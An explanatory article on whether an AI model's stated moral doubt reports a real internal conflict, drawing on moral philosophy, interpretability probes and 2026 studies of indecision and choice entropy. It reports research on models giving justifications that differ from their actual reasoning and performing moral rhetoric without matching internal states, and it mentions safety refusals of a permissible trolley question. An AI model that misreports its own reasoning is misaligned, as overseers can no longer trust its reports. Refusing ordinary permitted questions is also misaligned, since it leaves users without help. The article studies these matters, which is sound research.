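# Does a language model's stated moral uncertainty reflect a real conflict inside it?

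## What a statement of moral doubt could be reporting

A large language model learns to predict the next word from a great deal of text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. When people ask these assistants for advice on hard moral questions, the model often expresses doubt, writing that there are strong considerations on both sides or that it feels torn. That statement may describe something happening in the model. It may also be a phrase the model learned in training, or something it wrote because a user asked how sure it was.

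The difference matters to anyone reading the model's advice. When a friend says "I'd report it, but I'm really not sure," the listener takes the doubt as information about the recommendation. A model's stated doubt (its hedges, confidence figures and refusals to choose) is useful in the same way only if it depends on how the model arrives at its choice. In this functional sense, a model has an internal conflict if strong considerations represented in it push its choice in opposite directions. Researchers can look for that without deciding whether the model feels anything.

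### One reply, five kinds of doubt

Suppose an office worker writes to a model about a colleague who has been padding expense claims by about £40 a month. The colleague is the only earner in a household with a sick child, and would probably lose the job if this came out. Should the worker report it? The model replies: "I'm torn. Honesty matters here, but so does the child, and I don't think there is a clear answer." (Both the case and the reply are invented.)

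The model may simply lack facts, such as whether the employer would dismiss the colleague or ask for the money back, and whether the child's treatment depends on the job. Doubt of this kind goes away when someone supplies those facts. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, allows that some apparent dilemmas exist only because the person facing them is missing a fact or believes something false. Models can point out missing facts when asked. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, treated spotting missing information as a skill separate from weighing moral features, and tested six models on both. When the task was to name further information that would help with short published stories, raters preferred the answers of four of the models to hand-picked answers from members of the public. So if missing facts were the only source of doubt,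 one would expect the reply to the office worker to mention a few, but it mentions none.

A statement of doubt could also report moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which action or principle is right even when the facts are settled. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat out, or she could buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether the meal is permissible. In the fraud case, the model might have no settled view on whether loyalty to a colleague can ever excuse silence about theft.

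A third condition involves no doubt about principles. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, described it in a 1965 essay that Cambridge University Press later put online as *Ethical consistency* (2009). Williams compared moral conflict with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire, and thought the comparison with desire was more apt. Someone who notices that two of their beliefs contradict each other has a reason to drop one, whereas someone with two desires that can't both be satisfied may well keep both. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) reduces Williams's account to three claims: a person ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. Circumstances, not logic, prevent the person from doing both. Williams's example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Williams argues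 that Agamemnon has two separate duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, which he cannot both fulfil as things stand, even though it looks as if he both ought and ought not to kill her. Similarly, in the fraud case, honesty towards the employer and care for the child conflict only because this job pays for the child's care.

A model that writes "you owe your employer honesty, and you owe that child some protection" has not contradicted itself on either Williams's or Beirlaen's account of obligation, even though the worker can't do both. The apparent contradiction arises from assuming that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Together, these assumptions imply that the worker has and doesn't have an obligation to do both. Williams rejected the first assumption, which philosophers call agglomeration.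 Beirlaen thinks that goes too far, since people combine obligations all the time, and would let obligations combine only where doing both is possible.

Indifference can produce the same words as conflict, even though nothing in the model strongly favors either option. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses at length, a concentration-camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Her reasons for saving each child are perfectly balanced, as are a shopper's reasons for taking either of two identical tins of soup. Someone who knew only that the reasons were balanced could not tell the mother's conflict from the shopper's indifference.

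Finally, the doubt may come from how the question is phrased. Kilov and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a scenario while keeping its moral content. The question's format can matter as much as its wording. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, quotes a finding that models sometimes gave directly opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief open answer. The model might have shown no hesitation if the office worker had written "stealing from the company" instead of "padding expense claims".

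### Conflict as opposing weights

To look for conflict, a researcher needs a measurable definition. Suppose each consideration in the fraud case contributes a number to the choice, positive if it favours reporting and negative if it favours silence. The sum of these numbers determines which option the model chooses and how firmly. The size of the weaker side's total is a separate quantity, which measures how much opposition the choice had to overcome. Internal conflict means that this total is large.

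Some invented numbers show why both quantities are necessary. Contributions of +5 for honesty and −4.8 for the child make a close conflict, because both are large and the net push is only +0.2. Contributions of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel exactly, but both are so small that the model is close to indifferent. With +9 and −7, the weaker side is larger than in either of the other cases, but the net push is +2, so reporting wins clearly.

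Asking the model for its weights will not necessarily recover the difference. Kilov and colleagues had their models give each morally relevant feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. That is a sensible way to compare features within one story. But on such a scale the close conflict comes out as 51 to 49 and the near indifference as 50 to 50, because the scaling throws away the overall strength. (It is also a stated weight, which may or may not match anything the model computes.)

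The +9 and −7 case is the most likely to mislead. A model in that condition would recommend reporting nearly every time, so an observer might conclude that its talk of being torn was for show. Williams's example of Agamemnon counts against that inference, because the claim Agamemnon decided against remains after he decides and acts. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, sets out the view Williams was attacking, on which the decision cancels the defeated moral demand and the conflict was only apparent. Williams held that the losing reason keeps its force and that regret for it can be fitting. Fives objects that Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that lost. Regret doesn't settle much in any case, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret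 the pain and still have done nothing wrong. The encyclopedia also reserves the term "genuine dilemma" for cases where neither requirement overrides the other, but it still counts a case with a clear winner as a conflict.

The disagreement between Williams and his opponents can, unusually, be tested in a language model. If the child's −7 still lowers the total when the model chooses, then making the child's situation less serious should make the recommendation to report firmer. If an earlier stage has already cancelled the −7, the same change should have no effect. The model has a conflict at the point of choice only in the first case, where the accurate reply would be something like "report it, though the child counts heavily against doing so".

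Moral uncertainty can produce the same numbers as conflict. MacAskill and colleagues represent an uncertain person as having a credence, or degree of belief between zero and one, in each of several moral theories. Each theory rates the options by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Their default rule is to multiply each rating by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose a model is split evenly between two one-sided theories, one that rates reporting at +10 and another that rates it at −9.6, both relative to silence. Half of each gives +5 and −4.8, the same figures as in the close conflict described earlier. An argument that one theory is false would distinguish the two cases. It would remove that theory's contribution in the uncertain model but wouldn't affect Williams's kind of conflict, in which the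 model already accepts both principles. The sums also assume that the two theories share a scale. Much of MacAskill and colleagues' book is about theories that don't, including some that rank the options without measuring how far apart they are.

### From activations to an answer

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers for a token, drawing on the numbers for the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

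If "report" and "silence" are the only possible answers, the formula gives "report" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where *d* is the score of "report" minus the score of "silence". Treating the net push as *d* gives the following probabilities for the invented cases.

| Case | Contributions | Chance of "report" | After a rewording that adds −0.5 | After halving the child's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
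| Close conflict | +5, −4.8 | 55% | 43% | 93% |
| Near indifference | +0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| Strong conflict, clear winner | +9, −7 | 88% | 82% | over 99% |

The spread of a model's choices (their choice entropy) hardly distinguishes close conflict from indifference. A researcher would have to repeat the question about 800 times for an ordinary statistical test to have a good chance of telling a 55% split, from close conflict, from a 50% split, from indifference. Rewording the question doesn't help, because a small nudge shifts the choices in both cases. Halving one consideration does distinguish them, because a model in close conflict then picks one option 93% of the time, while an indifferent model's choices barely change.

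A real model has thousands of activations per token at every layer, not two labelled contributions. Researchers have to test whether anything in those activations behaves like a +5 and a −4.8, and they have two basic tools for doing so.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs many texts through the model, some with the property (say, a child at risk of harm) and some without, and records the activations. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, and tests it on new texts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses this method to test whether a model has structured representations of moral distinctions, whereas most earlier work only scored the model's answers. An earlier paper in the same series found that probes could pick out moral content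 as early as the first layer of OLMo-2, an openly available model. The first layer has done very little processing, so a successful probe there may be picking up little more than vocabulary. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that information can be decodable from a model even if the model doesn't use it.

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction that a probe has found. The researcher adds some multiple of that direction to the activations as the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. In the fraud case,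 the equivalent would be to turn down a "harm to the child" direction without changing the worker's message, and see whether the model becomes more likely to recommend reporting.

### Three explanations of the reply

The simplest explanation of "I'm torn" is that the model is reporting a state it is in. People often hedge when their reasons are balanced and write plainly when they aren't, so a model can predict their writing better if it links hedges to balanced reasons. When it chooses the word "torn", it can also draw on its activations from reading the dilemma. There is some evidence that a suitable state exists. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to read two signals from a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, one for duty-based and one for consequence-based ethics. The model's choices wavered more where the two signals disagreed more,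 with a correlation of 0.362. This accounts for about 13% of the variation, and the paper has not yet shown that the link holds after controlling for the difficulty of the scenarios. A model could be reporting a state that makes its choices waver when it hedges, but the correlation concerns only choices, so it doesn't show whether hedges ever report such a state.

A sceptic can explain the same reply as a learned manner. Developers train assistants to be balanced on contested subjects, and human raters tend to like a thoughtful tone. A model could satisfy both by saying "there are considerations on both sides" whenever a question sounds moral, whatever its own leanings. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis about moral explanations in general, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". The hypothesis is that alignment training gives models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning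 without the development that underlies it in people. Two of the paper's findings fit this. Some models gave justifications typical of a high stage of moral development for choices typical of a low one, and all the models reasoned across different dilemmas with a consistency that the paper calls near-robotic and that people don't show. If a model hedges about a £40 fiddle in the same way it hedges about euthanasia, a learned manner is the more likely explanation.

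The remaining possibility is that the model makes up its doubt when asked. If someone asks how sure it is, it gives a degree of confidence, much as an improvising actor invents a childhood when asked about one. Freire and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Shanahan and colleagues, which treats a model's conversation as role-play. The model could recognise, as any stranger could, that the fraud case is the sort of problem people find hard, and write a suitably troubled reply. Its stated doubt would then rise and fall with the difficulty of the question but have no connection to its own weights. Models do sometimes explain a decision in a way that differs from how they reached it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared the reasoning models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards, on 200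 ambiguous dilemmas. The main type of argument changed between the two on at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model that could be compared.

### The facsimile problem

A close reading of the reply may not be enough to choose between these explanations. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that a model hasn't necessarily weighed the right considerations just because its reply names them and appears to weigh them with some care. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The facsimile problem is that moral performance can occur without moral competence.

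Accounts of the problem differ slightly, and the difference affects what would count as solving it. Freire and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Henselmans and colleagues argue that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind an answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. A model that worked out a reply to a wholly new dilemma, but by a process unlike the reasoning in its answer, would pass on the first description and fail on the second. The second description matters more for stated doubt, because "I'm torn" implies strong considerations on opposite sides, and a model could say it about a new dilemma without any such opposition inside it.

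Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to make a facsimile fail. According to UAB Reporter, these tests would use questions a model is unlikely to have seen, in several wordings and formats, with details varied one at a time. Some of the details should matter morally, such as whether a lie protects a surprise party, and others shouldn't, such as the day of the week someone tells it. Henselmans and colleagues instead cross-examined nine models on their own arguments, on the theory that a facsimile should fail when someone challenges its individual steps. The models scored well above the minimum on every measure. This is evidence against the crudest kind of facsimile, a memorised speech with nothing to back it up. It is weaker evidence against a fluent facsimile, because the defence is more text from the same model, and training can also instil skill in argument.

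In their results, defences that failed to give sufficient grounds tended to contain more epistemic hedges, words such as "might" and "perhaps". Models may hedge where their case is weak, which would fit the view that stated doubt reports a state of the model. But other language models scored the defences, and they may have marked answers down for hedging.

Haas and colleagues call a related difficulty pluralism. Freire and colleagues explain that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. If asked about the fraud ten times, it might argue six times as a stern auditor and four times as a loyal friend, without hesitation each time. Its choices would be split almost evenly, even though no two considerations had conflicted in any of the ten runs.

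### Where the explanations come apart

All three explanations allow for the same reply, so telling them apart requires changing something and seeing whether the stated doubt changes with it. The predictions for the fraud case are roughly as follows.

| Change | Doubt reports a state | Doubt is a learned manner | Doubt is composed on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the fraud from £40 to £40,000 a month | Doubt shifts in step with the model's own weights | Much the same hedge, since the topic is the same | Doubt shifts to suit what any reader would think |
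| Ask only for advice, with no mention of certainty | Doubt appears when strong considerations oppose each other | Hedge appears anyway | Hedge mostly disappears |
| Add "I assume you find this one easy" | Little change | Little change | Doubt drops, though the choice stays the same |
| Turn down the child's welfare by steering | Choice and stated doubt both move | Choice moves and the hedge stays | Choice moves; the hedge stays, unless the model can read an answer it has already written |
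| Compare the model before and after assistant training | Doubt follows the weights in both versions | Hedging grows with training, whatever the weights | Doubt follows the question in both versions |

The steering row is more informative than the row on raising the sum of money. Raising the sum changes the text, which gives the model new material for composing a reply and also changes how the considerations weigh against each other, so a shift in doubt fits two of the explanations. Steering leaves the worker's message unchanged. If the stated doubt still shifts before the model has written any answer it could read back, something internal caused the shift. That comes close to showing that the report is grounded, meaning that the internal state causes the report and doesn't just happen to match it. It isn't conclusive, because a clumsy intervention can disturb many things at once, including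 the model's wording.

The explanations can also be true together. People learn the word "torn" from other people, and most still use it accurately. A model might learn to hedge entirely from assistant training and still hedge only when its considerations conflict. Its stated doubt would then be both a learned habit and a report of that conflict. The sceptic therefore has to show that the model keeps hedging after the conflict is gone, not just that it learned to hedge in training.

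## Recording how much doubt a model states

To test these predictions, researchers have to record how much doubt a model states, and the amount they find depends on how they ask. They can make the model choose between two options, add an undecided option such as flipping a coin, ask for a confidence rating, or let the model write freely and score the text for hedging.

A model that described its own state with perfect accuracy would answer roughly as follows for the three invented sets of weights from the fraud case.

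| Method | Close conflict (+5, −4.8) | Near indifference (+0.1, −0.1) | Strong conflict, clear winner (+9, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Either answer | Either answer | "Report" |
| Coin option | "Flip a coin" | "Flip a coin" | "Report" |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Free text | Strong reasons on both sides, no verdict | Little reason to prefer either | A verdict, with the child's claim set against it |

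Of the four ways to record stated doubt, only free text can distinguish a close conflict from indifference, or show that there were strong reasons against the option the model clearly favored. It is also the hardest to score.

### Forced choices and coin flips

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses prompts similar to the fraud case, in which someone witnesses an offence by a person they know. The model must answer "Yes" or "No" and give a reason. The yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but the model can express doubt only in the reason.

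McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, measured how much indecision a forced choice hides in people. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also answer "flip a coin". On one question, the first group split 54 to 6, which looks like near-consensus. In the second group, 35 people chose the coin flip, 22 chose the patient the first group had favored, and 5 chose the other patient.

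Across the 15 questions, people chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers. If these hesitant people had chosen at random when forced, the patients the majority favored would have received about 77% of the forced votes. If they had chosen like everyone else, the figure would have been 89%. The actual figure was 83%, so neither assumption matches how hesitant people choose when they have to.

A forced answer can also misstate a model's verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) had 16 models agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas, and human coders read a sample of the full responses. The agree/disagree format overcounted endorsement of the proposed action by 38%. One reason is that a model that rejects "they should not do it" may be hedging or treating the action as merely permissible. In 13% of the coded responses, the model's reasoning contradicted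 its stated decision.

An undecided option brings hesitation into the open without explaining it. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons why people flip: the options may be too alike, both may be bad or both good, each may be better in some respect, or the person may not want to "play god". They turned most of these into formulas. In the formula for options that are too alike, choosing patient A scores $u(A)-u(B)$, where *u* is how much the person values giving that patient the kidney. Choosing B scores the reverse, and the coin has a fixed score $\lambda$. The probability of flipping is then

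$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{u(A)-u(B)}+e^{u(B)-u(A)}}.$$

With an invented $\lambda$ of 1, someone who values the two equally flips 58% of the time, and someone who sees a difference of 2 flips 27% of the time.

The researchers fitted each formula to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once in a larger survey. The formula described above fit best for 29 of them, and one in which people flip when both options are attractive fit best for 22. The conflict formula, in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, did not fit best for anyone. This is some evidence that people often flip the coin for reasons other than conflict. But the conflict formula counts any trade-off as a conflict, however trivial, so it is a poor test of whether people flip when strong considerations oppose each other.

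A model's refusal to answer need not reflect doubt either. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had seemed reluctant to divert it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, traced this to safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I...?". When asked "Is it morally permissible...?", all four OpenAI models in the study converged on diverting the trolley. An office worker would naturally ask "Should I report it?", so a refusal in the fraud case might have the same cause.

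### Confidence ratings

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models to judge each of 100 scenarios and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In the sample responses to the standard trolley problem, all five permitted diverting the trolley, with ratings from 3 to 5. In the footbridge version, where the only way to save five people is to push a stranger into the trolley's path, Gemini 3 Flash permitted the push with a rating of 5, and the other four models forbade it with ratings of 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher rating on the footbridge case, where the models disagreed, than on the standard one, where they agreed (4 versus 3). These are single illustrative answers, so they show only that models can give high ratings while disagreeing with each other.

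It is also unclear what such a number measures. A model with weights of +9 and −7 could be very confident that reporting is right and still consider the case far from one-sided. Asking for a rating can also change the answer or prompt doubt the model would not otherwise have expressed. And a model may give high numbers whatever its state. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models' confidence scores were almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct.

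### Scoring free text

The easiest way to score hedging is to count words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted the confidence words in an explanation, such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted the number of uncertainty words, such as "seems" and "perhaps", and expressed the result per 100 words. This works on a large scale, but it can miss obvious doubt. The invented reply to the office worker ("I'm torn. Honesty matters here, but so does the child...") contains none of the paper's examples of uncertainty words.

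Researchers can also have a second language model rate an answer's hedging from 1 to 5. *Jagged Judges* (2026) and *Clash of Languages* (2026), which deals with political questions, use the same rubric. It counts opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty as hedging, so a model that wrote "report it, though the child counts heavily against doing so" would score as hedging even if it had no doubt about the verdict. A researcher studying internal conflict would want separate scores for uncertainty about the verdict and for the strength of the opposing reasons.

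Elkins and Chun found that models used as judges tended to record abstentions as verdicts for one side, which erases the answers that matter most here. Two human coders who sorted free-form answers from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study into five categories of blame agreed on only 66.1% of them. Agreement rose to 88.7% when they just had to say whether the answer blamed the person asking.

### Why readers disagree about hedges

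Readers who agree that a sentence is a hedge may still disagree about how much doubt it conveys. Petridis and colleagues compared models with a human benchmark that combines 20 earlier studies of probability words. People broadly agree on most of these words, but some readers put "possible" near 0% and others near 50%, so few readers' estimates are close to the human average of about 37%. The 19 models averaged about 51% for "possible", and their estimates varied more for it than for any other expression.

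Context, expertise and prior beliefs all affect how people interpret words that express uncertainty, and people are less precise about negative words, such as "unlikely", than about positive ones. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer explanations raised readers' confidence in a model's answer, whether or not the answer was accurate.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and ten language models to judge how certain another person was from that person's wording. Seven of the models gave broadly human-like numbers. However, the models' ratings depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true, even though the task was to judge someone else's certainty. If the same happens with moral statements, a model judge that favours reporting the colleague would rate "you should probably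 report it" as more certain than a judge that favours silence would.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had five people score each of 10,000 hedged answers to factual questions for confidence, from 0 to 100. To remove careless scores, they kept only those within one standard deviation of the average that reliable annotators gave for that level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, and 1,622 expressions with at least three scores each. Some of the discarded scores were mistakes, such as 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removes scores from people who honestly read a hedge in an unusual way, so the cleaned data understate how much readers disagree.

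The researchers trained a small model on human scores, and it predicted the remaining averages with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 14 to 17 for GPT-5. Its scores are useful for factual hedges, where the number means confidence that an answer is correct. "I'm torn" is harder to place on the scale, because a score of 50 could mean two strong conflicting reasons or none. Any measure that compares a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence has this problem.

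### The kidney-allocation study

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' indecision with people's. They gave 14 of McElfresh and colleagues' scenarios to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Each scenario described two patients by age, drinks per day and number of dependent children. Nine scenarios varied one of these attributes, and five required a trade-off, such as a younger patient who drinks against an older one who doesn't. In each of 60 runs, a model answered all 14 scenarios in the same order, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

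In the forced-choice version, people chose against the majority in 17.31% of responses. Across the eight tabulated models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each model, "the majority" appears to mean that model's own usual choice, because calculating the percentages that way from the study's scenario-by-scenario results matches the reported figures for every tabulated model except GPT-4o. On that reading, a model that always picked the patient most people rejected would still score zero.

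The researchers then added "Flip a coin" as a third option. People used it across most of the scenarios. The models rarely did, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people.

A model might avoid the coin because it seems a flippant way to decide who lives. The researchers therefore tried four other wordings of the undecided option: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely chose it, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the wordings means that there are strong reasons on both sides ("Both patients deserve the kidney" comes closest), so a model in that state might have had no option that fit.

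Other changes to the set-up made little difference. When the conversation left out earlier answers, three models chose the coin slightly more often. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, always flipped in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, eventually made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flip almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish at that point.

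The result is good evidence that these models seldom choose an undecided option from a list of answers, but they may still express indecision when they answer in prose. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, answers without a verdict came mainly from the free-form prompt, even though the structured prompts included a label for them.

The models in the kidney study date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the coin-flip test on 2026 models. The closest is Madur's study, whose models, most of them from 2026, were forced to choose and gave the same verdict all three times on at least 93 of the 100 scenarios. This suggests that newer models are still consistent when they have to choose, but it doesn't show whether they would choose a coin flip if offered one.

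### Training models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach indecision to four open models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 14B. They used McElfresh and colleagues' larger survey, in which 132 people each made 40 decisions about randomly generated patients and had the option of flipping a coin. Each person's first 30 decisions served as training examples and the last 10 as the test.

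Before training, none of the four models ever chose the coin. After training, they chose it often and predicted people's answers more accurately, improving from 45% correct to 66% in the best case. But over 60% of the models' undecided answers were in cases where the human had not hesitated, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the human had hesitated.

A model that flipped the coin at random would do about as badly. If people choose the coin in 30% of their answers, as they did in the earlier survey, then 70% of random flips will be on questions where the person did not hesitate. A model that flips at random a quarter of the time will also miss three quarters of the human hesitations. The models seem to have learned from training roughly how often people hesitate, but very little about when they do.

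Part of this failure was probably unavoidable, because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding. Of the 132 people, 26 never used the coin, and no model could tell from the patients alone whether it was predicting one of those 26. A decision tree, a simple rule-based classifier, was right 64% of the time when the researchers fitted one tree to everyone's decisions, and 71% when they fitted a separate tree to each person.

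### Sixty answers from one model

Sixty people can split 50 to 10 even if each of them is certain, so the 17.31% may measure disagreement between people rather than doubt within any of them. Sixty answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times, so there is little reason to expect them to vary as much as answers from 60 people.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are asking whether the model's answers match the overall distribution of human judgements, not treating the model as a population. They say this match is what matters when an institution puts every case to the same system. They also tested whether models could imitate individuals, by showing each model 20 of a person's forced choices and asking it to predict the other 20. With those examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%, while a decision tree fitted to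 the same 20 choices reached 77%. The researchers conclude that randomness in a model's answers is no substitute for the variety among people.

That is a fair defence if the question is whether to let a model allocate kidneys, since a single system could turn a contested choice into a uniform policy. But it doesn't make the 17.31% a measure of doubt. The objection applies less to the coin-flip results, because each person could express indecision on every question.

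A better comparison for the models' 0.24% to 6.19% is how often a person changes their answer when asked the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments of this kind, with 30 and 82 participants. They answered kidney scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some scenarios came up in every session.

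## Testing whether the model's choices waver

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. Unlike the people in the kidney experiments, the model doesn't remember its earlier choices. The counts are evidence about its doubt that doesn't depend on what it writes about being torn.

### Choice entropy

Choice entropy measures how evenly the repeated choices are spread. With two options, if *p* is the share of answers that recommend reporting, the entropy in bits is

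$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Suppose the model answers the fraud question ten times and recommends reporting the fraud in eight of its answers. The base-2 logarithm of 0.8 is −0.32 and the base-2 logarithm of 0.2 is −2.32, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and a five–five split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Entropy changes little near an even split, so a six–four split still gives 0.97 bits.

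The result also depends on the temperature setting. When a model answers in a single token, the software divides the difference between the two options' scores by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. The invented model with weights of +9 and −7 recommends reporting 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, over 99% at 0.4, and every time at 0. Between them, the studies below used all three settings, so comparing their raw figures makes little sense.

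### Within a wording and between wordings

People ask the same question in different words, so a careful researcher uses several wordings and pools the answers. The entropy of the pooled answers then has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}H(p_w)+B.$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of "report" answers under wording *w*, and $\bar p$ is the average share across all *n* wordings. The first part is the average entropy within a wording, and the remainder, *B*, is the entropy between wordings. *B* is zero if every wording produces the same split, and it grows as the splits differ more.

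The table gives invented counts of "report" answers, out of ten, for three models and four wordings of the fraud question.

| Wording | Even split throughout | Follows the wording | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I report it?" | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| "Is reporting it the right thing to do?" | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| "Should I keep quiet?" | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| "Is keeping quiet the right thing to do?" | 5 | 0 | 1 |
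| **Total entropy** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Within wordings** | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.68 bits |
| **Between wordings** | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |

All three models recommend reporting in 20 of 40 answers, but the model in the middle column says yes to whatever the question proposes. It is never close to balance, because each wording settles its answer. For a model to have even a 50% chance of giving ten identical answers, the net push on its choice must be about 2.6 in one direction. The close conflict (+5, −4.8) has a net push of only 0.2, so to reach 2.6 the wording would have to contribute about half as much as the sick child.

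The model in the left-hand column splits its choices evenly when the wording stays the same. A close conflict would produce this split, but so would indifference, or switching between acting as the stern auditor and as the loyal friend. Switching is especially likely when a model writes out its reasoning first, because one randomly chosen word near the start can commit it to a side.

Small samples also create a little entropy between wordings by chance. If a model's true split were exactly even under all four wordings, ten answers to each would still give about 0.06 bits of it on average.

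### Sensitivity to wording that looks like doubt

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied this split to 28 models, now several generations old, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. They put each scenario in six forms, using three question templates, each with the two options in both orders. They sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. Their consistency score is one minus the entropy between forms.

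Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. However, six of the smallest models seemed unsure even in the clear scenarios. The three from OpenAI were fairly certain when a question kept the same form, but their answers changed with the template and the order of the options. The other three, from Google and the open research project BigScience, gave similar answers across forms and were uncertain in all of them. Because the clear scenarios were easy, neither pattern is likely to reflect a moral conflict.

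In the ambiguous scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, had an average total entropy of only 0.7 bits, about the same as an 80–20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the commercial models their own preferences, which carried over to hard cases.

The method could have overstated the models' uncertainty by treating refusals as wavering. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular form, the researchers recorded an even split, which adds a full bit of entropy within that form.

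### Differences between models and between dilemmas

If wavering reflects conflict, it should depend heavily on the dilemma. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) found that it depended more on the model. They gave 32 open models trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They used nine kinds of problem, such as young against old or more lives against fewer, with 1,000 scenarios of each. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output, so they didn't need to sample answers.

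Most of Google's Gemma models were confident whatever was at stake, while Meta's Llama models tended to be much less confident. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are very unsure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. Averages over 1,000 scenarios can hide large differences between individual dilemmas, so a model's uncertainty may still depend on the dilemma. But high entropy may also be a general tendency of one model, so comparing the same model on two dilemmas is safer than comparing two models on one.

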